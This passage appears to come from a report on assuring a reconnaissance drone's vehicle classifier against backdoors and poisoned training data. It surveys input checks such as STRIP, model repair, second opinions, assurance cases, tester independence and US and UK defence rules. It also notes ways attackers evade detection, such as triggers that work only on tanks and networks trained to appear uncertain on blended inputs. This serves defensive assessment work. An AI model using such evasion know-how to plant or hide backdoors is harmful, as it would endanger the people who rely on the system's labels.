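(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*).

The *u* cancels out, so the result no longer depends on how the program handles *x* + *y* itself. All three calculations are right together at least 0.85³, or about 61%, of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, so an attacker who had sabotaged one particular sum would gain nothing.

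This requires a known rule for working out the label of one input from the labels of other, random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues have such rules for cases where the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has one for pictures of tanks, since the labels of two random vehicle pictures don't determine the label of a third. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models, which seems fair.

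Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, is no substitute for repairing the model. It assumes that the network is right about most pictures close to the original. With a backdoor, this is false because the panel that triggers it appears in every copy.

Selective Amnesia is the practical way to repair a model without first detecting a backdoor. It lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models by about one percentage point, or 20 extra errors in 2,000 pictures. That may be acceptable if the errors aren't concentrated on tanks. Pruning isn't suitable for every model, since it left TrojAI's clean models with only 51% accuracy. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) object in *STRIP* that repairing every fielded model is cumbersome when most are harmless, and propose checking the input pictures instead.

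### Checking each picture in flight

STRIP relies on a weakness of triggers that work on any picture. The software blends the incoming picture with, say, ten clean ones and classifies each blend. If the original shows an ordinary tank, blending it with trucks and cars should make the network unsure. If it contains a strong trigger, the network should keep answering "civilian car" with confidence. The measure is the average entropy of the scores,

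*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ*ₙ* Σ*ᵢ* *yₙᵢ* log₂ *yₙᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of blends and *yₙᵢ* is the score of class *i* for blend *n*. Scores of 0.96 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other four give an entropy of about 0.3, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2. The software raises an alarm when *H* falls below a threshold, which the developer sets using clean pictures alone.

This formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether the labels agree. If the network confidently labelled three blends as tank, truck and car, *H* would be low and would trigger a false alarm. The drone's software should therefore also count the labels, which takes no extra time.

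With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, Gao and colleagues' method missed no triggered pictures in four of five tests on digits, small photographs and road signs. In the fifth it missed 1.85%, although the abstract gives an overall figure of less than 1%. All the triggers were digital. A follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), extends the method to other types of data but still relies on triggers that work on any input.

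That is a serious limitation for the drone, because the yellow panel may work only on tanks. Blending weakens the tank as well as the panel, so the classifier's answer may change as it would for a clean picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against such triggers. An attacker can also train the network to give uncertain predictions for blends that contain the trigger. When they tested this, the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, but clean pictures then had abnormally high entropy, which the developer could notice before fielding.

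On a data-centre processor, checking ten blends added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. A small onboard chip that handles one picture at a time would have to make eleven predictions, one for the original picture and one for each blend. If each takes 20 milliseconds, the total is 220 milliseconds. The drone should therefore run the check once per vehicle, not on every frame. With 200 vehicles in a flight, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about two false alarms.

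Another safeguard is to reject pictures unlike those in the training data. The software can measure how far the model's internal representation of a picture lies from the average for each class, and report "unknown" if all five distances are large. This takes very little computing, but the model file must declare the representation as an output. The check helps with haystacks and unfamiliar terrain, but it can miss a tank with a panel, because a backdoor may give the tank a representation much like a car's. In the first snow of winter, it may correctly reject nearly everything, leaving the crew without a classifier.

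One TrojAI team blurred pictures to remove fine-grained triggers. Blurring takes little computation, but it would leave a trigger such as a plain yellow panel largely intact and make distant tanks harder to recognise.

### A second opinion

A thermal camera with its own classifier helps against the painted panel, but it would miss a trigger that affects both images, such as a row of fuel drums. It also adds weight and a second prediction for each vehicle, and it produces many more alarms than STRIP. If the colour classifier is right 95% of the time and the thermal one 90%, with independent errors, exactly one of them is wrong for

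0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%

of vehicles. That is 28 disagreements in a flight with 200 vehicles, nearly all of them innocent.

A second model for the same camera avoids the extra hardware but still doubles the computing. It should have a different backbone, different training images and different labellers, or it may have learned the same rule for the panel. Two models that are each 95% accurate and make independent errors would disagree on at least 9.5% of vehicles. If they disagree on only 2%, they probably share most of their weaknesses, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct classification than it appears.

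A person has to settle these disagreements. Software can't do it by picking the answer with the higher score, because a backdoor can produce a very confident wrong answer. At five seconds each, an operator could look at 28 vehicles in under two and a half minutes, or all 200 in about 17 minutes.

Human confirmation protects only against errors that reach a human. If an operator has to confirm every "tank" label before anyone acts on it, they should catch a civilian car mislabelled as a tank. But when the yellow panel makes the classifier label a tank "civilian car", nobody checks. An operator who has seen the classifier be right many times may also confirm its label without looking at the picture properly, so the screen should show the label only after the operator has identified the object. Human confirmation also fails if the enemy jams the link that carries the pictures.

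### What to do with the drone

If reviewers trace the computed pattern to the 50 panelled tanks in the training images, the unit should reject the current model. The developer should correct the labels, remove the altered pictures, have someone else check the contractor's remaining work, and train a new classifier from random weights or a trusted backbone. If nobody finds a cause in the data, the developer should also change the backbone, because the downloaded weights are then a likely source.

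If the developer were a foreign supplier who refused to release the training data, the unit could try Selective Amnesia on its own images. Ten per cent of the drone's dataset would be 2,000 images, which one person could relabel in 100 minutes at three seconds each. The repaired model would still need restrictions, because nobody could confirm that the backdoor was gone.

If the unit needs the drones before a replacement is ready, the suspect classifier can help direct the operator's attention, but its label must never remove a vehicle from the list. The operator looks at every vehicle the detector finds, starting with those labelled "civilian car", and the drone sends no labels to the fusion system. If the link can't carry the pictures, or the operator has no time to look at them, the unit should fly with the classifier switched off.

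## Putting the evidence together for a fielding decision

Suppose the unit rejected the drone's first classifier, and the developer has since trained a replacement from random weights on corrected data. The assessor has repeated the checks and collected the hashes, slice scores, graph comparisons and trigger search results. Somebody must decide from these results whether the drone may fly with the new classifier. An assurance case sets out the reasoning so that whoever signs the decision can see which result supports which claim.

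### Linking a claim to evidence

One method for building such a case is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram of claims and supporting evidence that the assessor fills in for the system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in a full case.

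The argument starts with a requirement for the whole drone, for example that it must not lead the unit to overlook a tank. The assessor then works out the classifier's share of that requirement, which is small if the operator looks at every vehicle and large if the operator looks only at those labelled "tank". Suppose the unit decides that, in daylight, the classifier must give a civilian label to fewer than 5% of tanks. The developer derives data requirements from this limit. Hawkins and colleagues sort such requirements into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The tester then reports that the classifier gave a civilian label to 8 of 400 tanks. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.0% to 3.9%, so the result supports the claim that the classifier meets the limit.

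Any of these steps can be wrong while the others are right. The 400 pictures may show the same three tanks, or 5% may be too many for a unit that expects to meet dozens of tanks. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a written justification at each step. They treat the original requirement as an assumption because it belongs to the safety case for the whole system. This means an assessor can build a sound case for the classifier on a requirement that nobody has checked with the crew.

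AMLAS also has a gap on tampering. It focuses on safety, and its argument patterns mainly cover accuracy and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues include security requirements only where they affect the safety of the output. If a reconnaissance drone labels a tank "civilian car", people are in danger whether snow or tampering caused the error, so the assessor has to add claims about tampering to the safety case.

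### The drone's case

The top claim for the replacement classifier might read, "In daylight, on sand, on grass and in towns, the classifier in this file helps an operator find military vehicles, and the operator will notice its serious errors." It covers one file, one use and one set of conditions. Eight smaller claims support it. The results in the table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would defeat it |
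|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements match the unit's use | Operating conditions signed by the unit | Crews find new uses for equipment | Somebody feeds the labels to a fusion system |
| The training data cover those conditions | Image counts by class, ground, angle and light | Few distinct vehicles | The unit flies in snow |
| Nobody has altered the images or labels | Source records; independent relabelling of all 20,000 | Correctly labelled pictures with a trigger | A cluster of wrong labels that nobody can explain |
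| The network's structure hides nothing | Comparison with a rebuilt graph | Tampering by the compiler | A path without a known purpose |
| The weights contain no usable backdoor | Training logs; trigger search tried on copies with planted backdoors | A kind of backdoor that the copies didn't include | A small pattern that works on this model alone |
| The drone carries the tested file | Hash read back from the drone; answers compared image by image | Changes in memory during flight | A hash that doesn't match |
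| The classifier is accurate enough in each important slice | New images from unseen sites and days | Wide intervals in small slices | An interval that extends beyond the limit |
| The operator notices serious errors | Trials with crews on full-length flights | Habit and fatigue | Crews miss planted errors |

The assessor should fill in the last column before the results arrive. After a developer has spent a year on a classifier, people can easily explain away an odd result. This is harder to do if they agreed beforehand that such a result would mean rejecting the claim.

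Measured accuracy also depends on the test labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements over the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. If the drone's score rises between two versions, the assessor should confirm that the same people labelled the test images by the same method for both.

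A case that depends on eight claims can be unconvincing even if each claim is fairly convincing. If each had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all eight were true would be 0.95⁸, or 66%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real drone, so the calculation only illustrates why counting the claims that pass is not enough, and why more work on the weakest claim is the most useful. Raising that claim from 70% to 90% helps far more than raising a strong one from 95% to 99%.

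### Checks that fail together

Assessors often support a doubtful claim with a second check. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same things. Let *b* be the share of backdoors that neither check can find, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of the remaining backdoors that each check misses. If the checks are independent for those remaining ones, the chance that both miss a backdoor is

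*b* + (1 − *b*) *m*₁ *m*₂.

Suppose each check misses 20% of backdoors overall. With no shared blind spot, both checks miss only 4%. If the shared blind spot *b* covers 15% of backdoors, each check misses about 5.9% of the other 85%, and both miss 15.3% of the total. A third check with the same blind spot would lower the share that every check misses only to 15.0%.

Several pairs of checks on the drone can miss the same problem. Spectral signatures and activation clustering can both miss a poisoned image that blends in with its class. Two trigger searches from different vendors may both assume that the trigger is a small patch. Digital signatures and hashes can't reveal changes made to a file before it was signed or hashed. Test images labeled by the contractor can't expose the contractor's own labeling errors.

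Repetition in flight has the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several consecutive frames, which compensates for an error in any one of them. This works when the errors are scattered, but a painted panel is in every frame, so the drone would get all of them wrong.

Checks are more likely to complement each other when they examine different things. Relabelling examines the pictures, a trigger search examines the weights, and a flight past a real panel examines the drone's behaviour. All three still fail if the developer hands over the wrong dataset and the wrong file. The assessor can measure how much two checks overlap by counting the copies with planted backdoors that both miss. Suppose each check misses 8 of 40 such copies. If the checks were independent, both would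 miss about 1.6 of the same copies (8 × 8 / 40). If both miss the same six, they should count as little more than one check.

### Who should produce the evidence

The developer knows the most about the classifier but also has the strongest reason to want it approved. Hawkins and colleagues therefore separate verification from development. They recommend more independence for more critical models, up to having a different organisation do the verification. The table divides the work for the drone among four parties, including a red team that plays the enemy.

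| Who | Evidence | Access needed | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Image sources, labelling records, training and conversion logs | Its own data, code and weights | The independent test images |
| Programme office | Requirements, threat model, the dataset's root hash | The supplier's records; intelligence about its suppliers | Permission to change data or weights |
| Independent tester | Relabelling, slice scores, graph comparison, trigger search | Training data, source code, weights, the installed version and several drones | Any stake in the delivery date |
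| Red team | Trials with real panels and camouflage; attempts to alter or extract the file | First a "captured" drone, later everything | The list of defences, in the first round |

The main American rule on this is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It distinguishes a test set that developers and testers share from an independent one that developers never receive. The independent set must have no images in common with the other sets and must include examples unlike the training data. In the drone example, the snow pictures would belong in the independent set.

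A hidden test set becomes less useful with each round of testing, because every reported failure tells the developer something about the set, and the developer can tune the next version to it. The tester should describe failures without releasing the images, for example by reporting that the classifier fails on tanks in towns, and should add new images after every round. In the manual, the independent set is also expected to grow over time, but for realism and broader coverage.

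If a supplier refuses to release its training data, code and weights, the unit can test only the drone's outputs. That leaves almost no support for four of the eight claims, which are about the coverage of the training data, tampering with the images or labels, the network's structure, and its weights. The contract has to include access from the start, because the buyer has little bargaining power after paying.

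### Changes that void the evidence

Evidence about one version of a classifier is of little use in judging the next. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Under the American manual, evaluators should consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another platform. Neither source specifies exactly which tests the drone's assessor should repeat. The table lists them for this case, inferred from how each check works.

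| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Slice scores, trigger search, installed-file comparison; data checks on new images | Checks on old images; graph comparison, if the structure is the same |
| A new camera | Image coverage, slice scores, trials with real triggers | Custody records, graph comparison |
| Recompression or a new compiler | Everything measured on the installed version | Data checks, full-precision weights |
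| New preprocessing code | Code review, slice scores | Data checks, hash of the weights |
| New terrain or season | Coverage and scores for those conditions | Checks for tampering |
| A new use for the labels | Requirements and operator trials | The measurements, though perhaps not the limits |
| A drone lost to the enemy | Any claim that depends on secret weights | Accuracy scores |

The evidence can stop applying when winter comes, even if nobody changes the drone. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to monitor the assumptions during use. In their example, a car approved for daylight measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets dark. Similarly, the drone could hide the labels when the camera's exposure settings indicate too little light.

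Contracts tend to be vague about updates. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists the question of whether retraining after award is routine maintenance or a change outside the contract. A supplier who treats it as maintenance may send a new model without telling anyone. The contract should therefore list the changes shown in the table and state who pays for the new tests.

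### What the rules require now

In the United States, the law closest to this report's subject is section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, in force since 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the Secretary of Defense must develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department buys. The section defines these systems to include source code, weights, training methods, development data and the software used to evaluate them. The framework must address insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The Secretary must then change the procurement rules so that contractors follow the framework.

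So far this gives the drone's assessor nothing to enforce, and a published version of the section 1513 framework is hard to find. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a progress update to Congress, due by 16 June 2026. Congress also wants the framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC took years to finalise, and its future is now unsettled. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* reports that the Pentagon has halted CMMC's next phase, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that officials were still working through contractors' comments in September.

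Even once Section 1513 takes effect in practice, a small drone may not be a high priority, because the section puts the most capable AI systems first and ties the level of security to the damage that theft or tampering could do. The section concerns security, so a supplier could comply fully and still deliver a classifier that fails in snow.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two neighbouring sections of the act. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide AI security policy, and section 1533 creates a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline for the security policy as 180 days. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* notes that the section also requires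 a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026. Both dates have passed, but public versions of the policy and the report are also hard to find.

Congress may go further and impose new reporting duties on large AI contractors, under a proposal described by Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Contractors would have to describe how they prevent tampering with model weights and report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill isn't law, and it would probably not apply to the drone's developer because it covers companies with at least $100 million in defence AI contracts.

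For testing, an assessor can rely on more settled texts. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that manuals state what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how. *DoD Manual 5000.101* governs operational testing, which is done under realistic conditions. It concentrates on supervised learning, which was used to train the drone's classifier, and excludes generative AI. It calls for testing the model on its own and inside the complete system, and for tracking its performance under adversarial attack. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, developmental stage. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that a separate manual on cyber testing had followed by March 2026. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test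 & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the same office as the guidebook, acknowledges that the methods and tools are still emerging.

After the operational test office issued the manual, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to cut its staff by about half, saying some of its functions were redundant. The office oversees a list of selected programmes, and the armed services' own test agencies carry out the tests, so the cut might not affect the testing of a small drone. But fewer people remain to question a test plan for a large system. Section 1507 of the 2026 act bars the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a certification.

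Britain's main text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to every defence project that includes AI and marks compulsory steps "must" and recommended ones "should". The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. That is honest, but it also lets a hurried project postpone the difficult parts. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review is due by November 2026.

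As a first step in putting JSP 936 into practice, each major defence organisation now has a senior officer responsible for overseeing it, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying JSP 936's requirements.

In 2021, NATO members agreed on principles for responsible military AI, including reliability and traceability. Their revised 2024 strategy calls for shared testing and evaluation arrangements. An assessor can use the principles as headings, but they don't set a pass mark for a vehicle classifier.

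The most relevant research programme is SABER, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It aims to build a model red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions, using physical and electronic means as well as software. In 2020, Shipp and colleagues wrote that researchers had not done enough work on how to evaluate the security of AI models. SABER addresses that problem for complete systems, but public results are hard to find, so the drone's unit will have to assemble its own red team.

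### Fielding quickly or testing first

None of these rules specifies how much testing is enough before the first flight, and Section 1513 requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing development.

There is a serious argument for rapid fielding. In slides, the Pentagon's own operational test office (DOT&E, 2024) predicted that the advantage in future conflicts will go to whichever side can improve its software "most rapidly & reliably". In GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*, lawmakers defend rapid-fielding offices as a way to outpace China. A test range also can't reproduce a war. Project Maven's software began to find Russian tanks in the snow only after the team retrained it on new satellite images, and more testing on the old images would not have helped. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes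 that technical measures may not correspond to performance in operations. It also argues that uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones, so the military could adapt its test safety rules and work faster.

If the drone's classifier would help a patrol notice an ambush, delaying it for six more months of testing could also lead to deaths, and those deaths won't appear in any test report.

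Those who want fuller testing reply that field use reveals only the errors that somebody notices. A problem with snow becomes apparent on the first winter flight, but a backdoor stays hidden until the enemy uses it, perhaps on every drone in the fleet at once. Crews also do not always find out what a vehicle really was, particularly if it was labelled "civilian car" and nobody looked at it again. Each update gives an attacker another opportunity, so the risk accumulates. If each update had a 1% chance of undetected tampering, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one such case in a year of fortnightly updates would be 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%.

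Jay Meil, chief data scientist at the defence contractor SAIC, supports parts of both arguments. In an interview with ExecutiveBiz, he describes the past 18 months of government buying as "all about adoption and advancement", and seems to approve of learning from working products instead of slides. He also warns that every model placed on a sensor becomes something an adversary can reach, and calls securing AI models a problem "that we are underappreciating".

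The case for fielding quickly is stronger for accidental errors, provided the unit records them and the developer can fix them within days. Tampering is a stronger reason to test first, because updates can't correct a fault that nobody has seen. Both sides can get much of what they want on a small classifier, since most of the tampering checks are fast. Software compares hashes, graphs and answers overnight. One person can relabel 2,000 new images in under two hours. Training the 80 copies needed to test a backdoor detector takes two to four days on ten processors. Collecting new images in the right weather takes the longest, and early, restricted use helps most with that step.

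Restricted use can start with a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs alongside a proven one without affecting any decision. Hawkins and colleagues recommend this as a form of integration testing. The drone's software would record the classifier's labels without showing them, and the tester would later compare them with what the operator saw. The unit gets its drones immediately, while the developer collects pictures from real operations. Those pictures need the same screening as any others, because an enemy may have staged the scenes.

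### Reaching the decision

The assessor should look first for reasons to reject the classifier, then for missing evidence, and only then for limits on its use. An assessor who starts with limits may be tempted to cover an unexplained result with a restriction. The assessor should compare the classifier with what the unit would do without it. A classifier that helps an operator look in the right place has to beat an operator working alone, whereas one that sends its labels straight to a fusion system has to be right without anyone checking.

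A limit works only if someone or something enforces it. A "Do not use in snow" warning on page 40 of a manual is weak, and requiring the crew to confirm the ground conditions before the labels appear is better. The approval should also identify one file by its hash, include an expiry date, and be signed by someone with the authority to accept the risk.

The replacement classifier in this example belongs in the second row of the table. Its tampering checks found nothing unexplained, but no one has tested it in snow, and the crew trials included only a few operators.

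| Decision | When it applies | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Independent evidence supports every claim, nothing on the list of defeating results has occurred, and the operator can catch the errors that remain | Labels guide the operator in all the conditions on the unit's list |
| Field with limits | The evidence is good for part of the intended use, and an enforceable restriction covers the rest | Daylight only, no snow, an operator looks at every vehicle, no labels go to the fusion system, approval lapses after six months |
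| Return for more evidence | A claim lacks support that somebody could still supply | Only 40 snow pictures, no source records for the contractor's images, or no hash read back from the drone; meanwhile the unit flies with the classifier switched off |
| Reject | A defeating result has occurred and nobody can explain or remove it, or the supplier refuses access that the use requires | An unexplained path in the graph, a small pattern that turns tanks into civilian cars, or a supplier who can't show which file it trained |
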